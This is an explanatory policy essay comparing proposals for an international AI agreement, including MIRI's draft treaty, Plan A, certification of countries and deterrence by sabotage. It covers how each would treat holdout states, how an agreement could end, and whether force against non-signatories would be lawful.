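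*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an online critique, points out that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode of the scenario, Chinese regulators consider a new training method safe and American ones want to ban it. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until they reach a compromise. A co-author of the scenario replied that even such improvised bargaining, with both sides able to see the research, would be better than the present situation, and invited critics to suggest a better procedure. But smaller countries would gain the most from fixed procedures, because they have little to threaten anyone with.

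The critique also warns that the monitoring equipment could let governments read almost everything people do with AI. The same author answered that the plan could still work if much more AI use were kept private, and that governments could abuse AI at least as easily under most of the alternatives. Even if that is right, the monitoring would give countries that already fear American or Chinese spying another reason to stay out.

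### Certifying countries

In 2023 the political scientist Robert Trager and several colleagues proposed a milder way to pressure outsiders. An international organisation would set minimum standards for civilian AI, audit whether each country's regulators enforce them, and certify countries rather than companies. Participating states would ban imports of products that contain AI from uncertified countries or were made with it. They could also refuse to export AI chips to those countries.

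Aviation already works somewhat like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards, and American officials assess whether other countries' regulators meet them. If a country's regulator fails, its airlines cannot add new flights to the United States. This gives the airlines a reason to want a competent regulator at home, and outsiders can help the government build one.

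Certification therefore suits a country that wants to regulate but lacks the means. An audit can identify what is missing, and the prospect of better trade gives the government a reason to fix it. A penalty without help would be less useful, since it would leave a poor country with even less money for inspectors.

Trade penalties affect only those who trade, and this is the proposal's obvious weakness. Terrorist groups and the militias that protect scam compounds have no exports to lose. Customs officers would also struggle to tell whether an engineer had used forbidden AI to design a car part. The proposal's defenders can reply that the penalties put pressure on the government, which does care about trade and has police. The closest evidence comes from the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that publishes lists of countries with poor controls on money laundering and terrorist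 finance. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries became more likely to make financing terrorism a crime, but this doesn't show whether they then caught more people.

The proposal also leaves out military AI. And few countries could afford to stop trading with the United States or China if either failed its audit.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence that needs no treaty, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to gain dominance by building superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks, then attack the power supply, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. Because each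 state would expect sabotage, none would try to gain dominance this way.

They argued that the great powers were already in this position, and that governments should make it more stable. For example, states could say in advance what they would not tolerate, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

Critics, including researchers at RAND, worry that a nuclear power might treat an attack on its data centres as the start of a war. The threat of attack might also fail because nobody knows exactly when to carry it out. The critique of Plan A notes that radar can detect incoming missiles, whereas the evidence of a dangerous AI project might be conflicting opinions from a panel of experts.

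Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2% chance each year that a rival is secretly rushing towards superintelligence. Intelligence services detect 90% of such attempts, but also raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. An alarm would then be correct only about 16% of the time, and a government that always acted on it would usually be attacking an innocent rival. If inspections under an agreement reduced the false alarm rate to 1%, an alarm would be correct about 65% of the time. The threat of sabotage would therefore be safer alongside an agreement than in place of one. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommended inspections.

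Attacks on nuclear programmes have had mixed results. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that this pushed Iraq into the secret weapons programme that inspectors later missed. The computer worm Stuxnet, reportedly the work of the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges around 2010, but Iran went on enriching uranium for years. It had still not built a bomb when those two countries bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

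The other proposals also include sabotage. MIRI's draft treaty allows it as a last resort. Plan A would put new Chinese data centres in Canada and new American ones in Mongolia, so that either country could lose its chips if the deal broke down. Friedman warns that this might tempt one side to strike first in a crisis or after a false alarm. The data centres would be vulnerable by design, unlike nuclear missiles on submarines, which discourage a first strike because they would survive it.

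### How an agreement would end

States would find a permanent ban harder to join, but the ban would be of little use if it ended too easily. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting their proposed ban once researchers have a several-year record of solving the problems of controlling AI and agree on methods that would work for superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to do the work. The United States and China would both have to consent, so either could keep the ban in force for everyone.

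A member could leave after twelve months' notice, compared with three months under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Before leaving, it would have to give up its large chip clusters and chip factories or make them permanently unusable. Without that condition, a country could build up its computing power as a member and then use it as an outsider. The twelve months' notice alone would not prevent this, since a country can build a frontier data centre in less time.

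A great power that had decided to leave would probably not hand over its chips. North Korea kept its plutonium when it left the nuclear treaty, though it had much less power to resist. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that they left out of the draft. Each superpower could install switches that permanently disable the other's chips, or new chips could stop working unless several countries regularly renewed their licences. Either option would make leaving much less attractive, but would also give a rival control over much of a country's economy.

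This problem is harder for Plan A because the plan lets computing power grow. In the interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo says that if the deal failed after some years, a new race could start with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before. The plan therefore calls for destroying the data centres built in the meantime. The MIRI draft would instead let its council cap chip production, which gives up some economic benefit but leaves less to destroy.

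According to Friedman, Plan A puts the chance that its agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years at 48%. If the risk stayed the same each year, the agreement would have about a 14% chance of lasting thirty years intact. A different treaty might last longer, but these figures suggest how politically difficult it would be to keep a ban in place for decades. Gan's model suggests a much shorter limit, since monitoring stops being worthwhile after about nineteen months in its main example. On either estimate, a government that signed would have to decide early what it would do if the agreement failed.

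### Three kinds of holdout

The proposals differ most in how well they would deal with particular outsiders:

| Proposal | Small state running open-weight models | Middle power with its own data centres | Great power |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Cannot recall published models, but would stop most new ones | Embargo on chips, with force as a last resort | Cannot work without both |
| Plan A | Cannot recall published models, but would ban new advanced ones | Shared benefits, but hardly any vote | Cannot work without both |
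| Certification | Help for regulators, weak penalties | Loss of export markets | Too important to exclude from trade |
| Threat of sabotage | Hardly any targets | Believable, but may drive the project underground | Believable only at the risk of war |

The case closest to what Harari seems to have in mind is a small state that lets people run open-weight models, and outside pressure would do little to stop that. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would only prevent its members from retraining published models on a large scale. An embargo would raise the price of chips, but a terrorist group would not need many and could rent them.

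The two great powers could do more by stopping the publication of new dangerous weights, which needs no cooperation from the small state. For models that are already public, countries would have to rely on better defences and on helping governments that want to catch criminals but can't.

An embargo would have more effect on a middle power, which could not easily replace advanced chips when they wore out. It would take a few years to work, though, and the country could meanwhile do a good deal of AI training on the chips it already had. According to SemiAnalysis, about 28% of the world's data-centre capacity is outside the United States and China. Few of these countries would want to lose access to both American and Chinese technology, so most would probably join the agreement on reasonable terms. The terms would have to give a real say in the rules to any country whose factories the embargo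 depended on.

If a great power stayed outside an agreement, the two main designs would have no coalition to enforce them. Sabotage might delay the United States or China, but both have nuclear weapons. The methods that would be most effective against outsiders therefore depend on the two most capable countries having already agreed to restrain themselves.

### Who may coerce a state that never agreed?

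A treaty normally binds only the states that accept it. Other countries can stop selling chips to a holdout without its consent, although trade agreements may limit the grounds on which they can do so. But the United Nations Charter forbids them from attacking the holdout's data centres except in self-defence or with the approval of the Security Council.

MIRI's draft relies on self-defence, arguing that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten every country, perhaps too quickly for anyone to wait. But the UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers would also allow a state to strike first when an attack is about to happen. Training a model is not an attack, however, and experts disagree about whether it would lead to anything comparable. Israel claimed self-defence when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, but the Security Council, including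 the United States, unanimously condemned the strike.

The draft puts conditions on the use of force. A member must have credible evidence, try other means first except in an emergency, explain its action publicly and stop when the threat is over. It may not annex territory or overthrow a government. Yet a single member could attack without prior approval, and the council would review the attack only afterwards. Because the council needs consensus, the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself.

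The draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. On a strict reading, a country that never signed could be attacked for training a model like DeepSeek-V3. That country would not be party to the members' promise to one another not to treat a justified attack as aggression.

The UN Security Council could provide better authority. In 2004 it required every state to adopt laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists, without seeking each state's consent, and it could do something similar for AI. However, any of its five permanent members can veto such a decision, so the Council could authorise force against Brazil or Japan but not against the United States, China or Russia, or against Britain or France, which are middle powers in AI.

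There is a serious argument for coercing states that have not agreed to the rules, because a country that builds a dangerous AI imposes a risk on billions of people who have not agreed to it either. If Scher and colleagues are right that superintelligence built with present methods could kill everyone, a government's refusal to sign is hardly enough reason to leave it alone. But this reasoning applies first to the two countries that lead AI development, and under the draft they would be the judges. Governments without frontier AI would have more reason to accept the rules if they helped to set them and if somebody other than the attacker judged the evidence before an attack. These steps would take time, which might be very short in an emergency.
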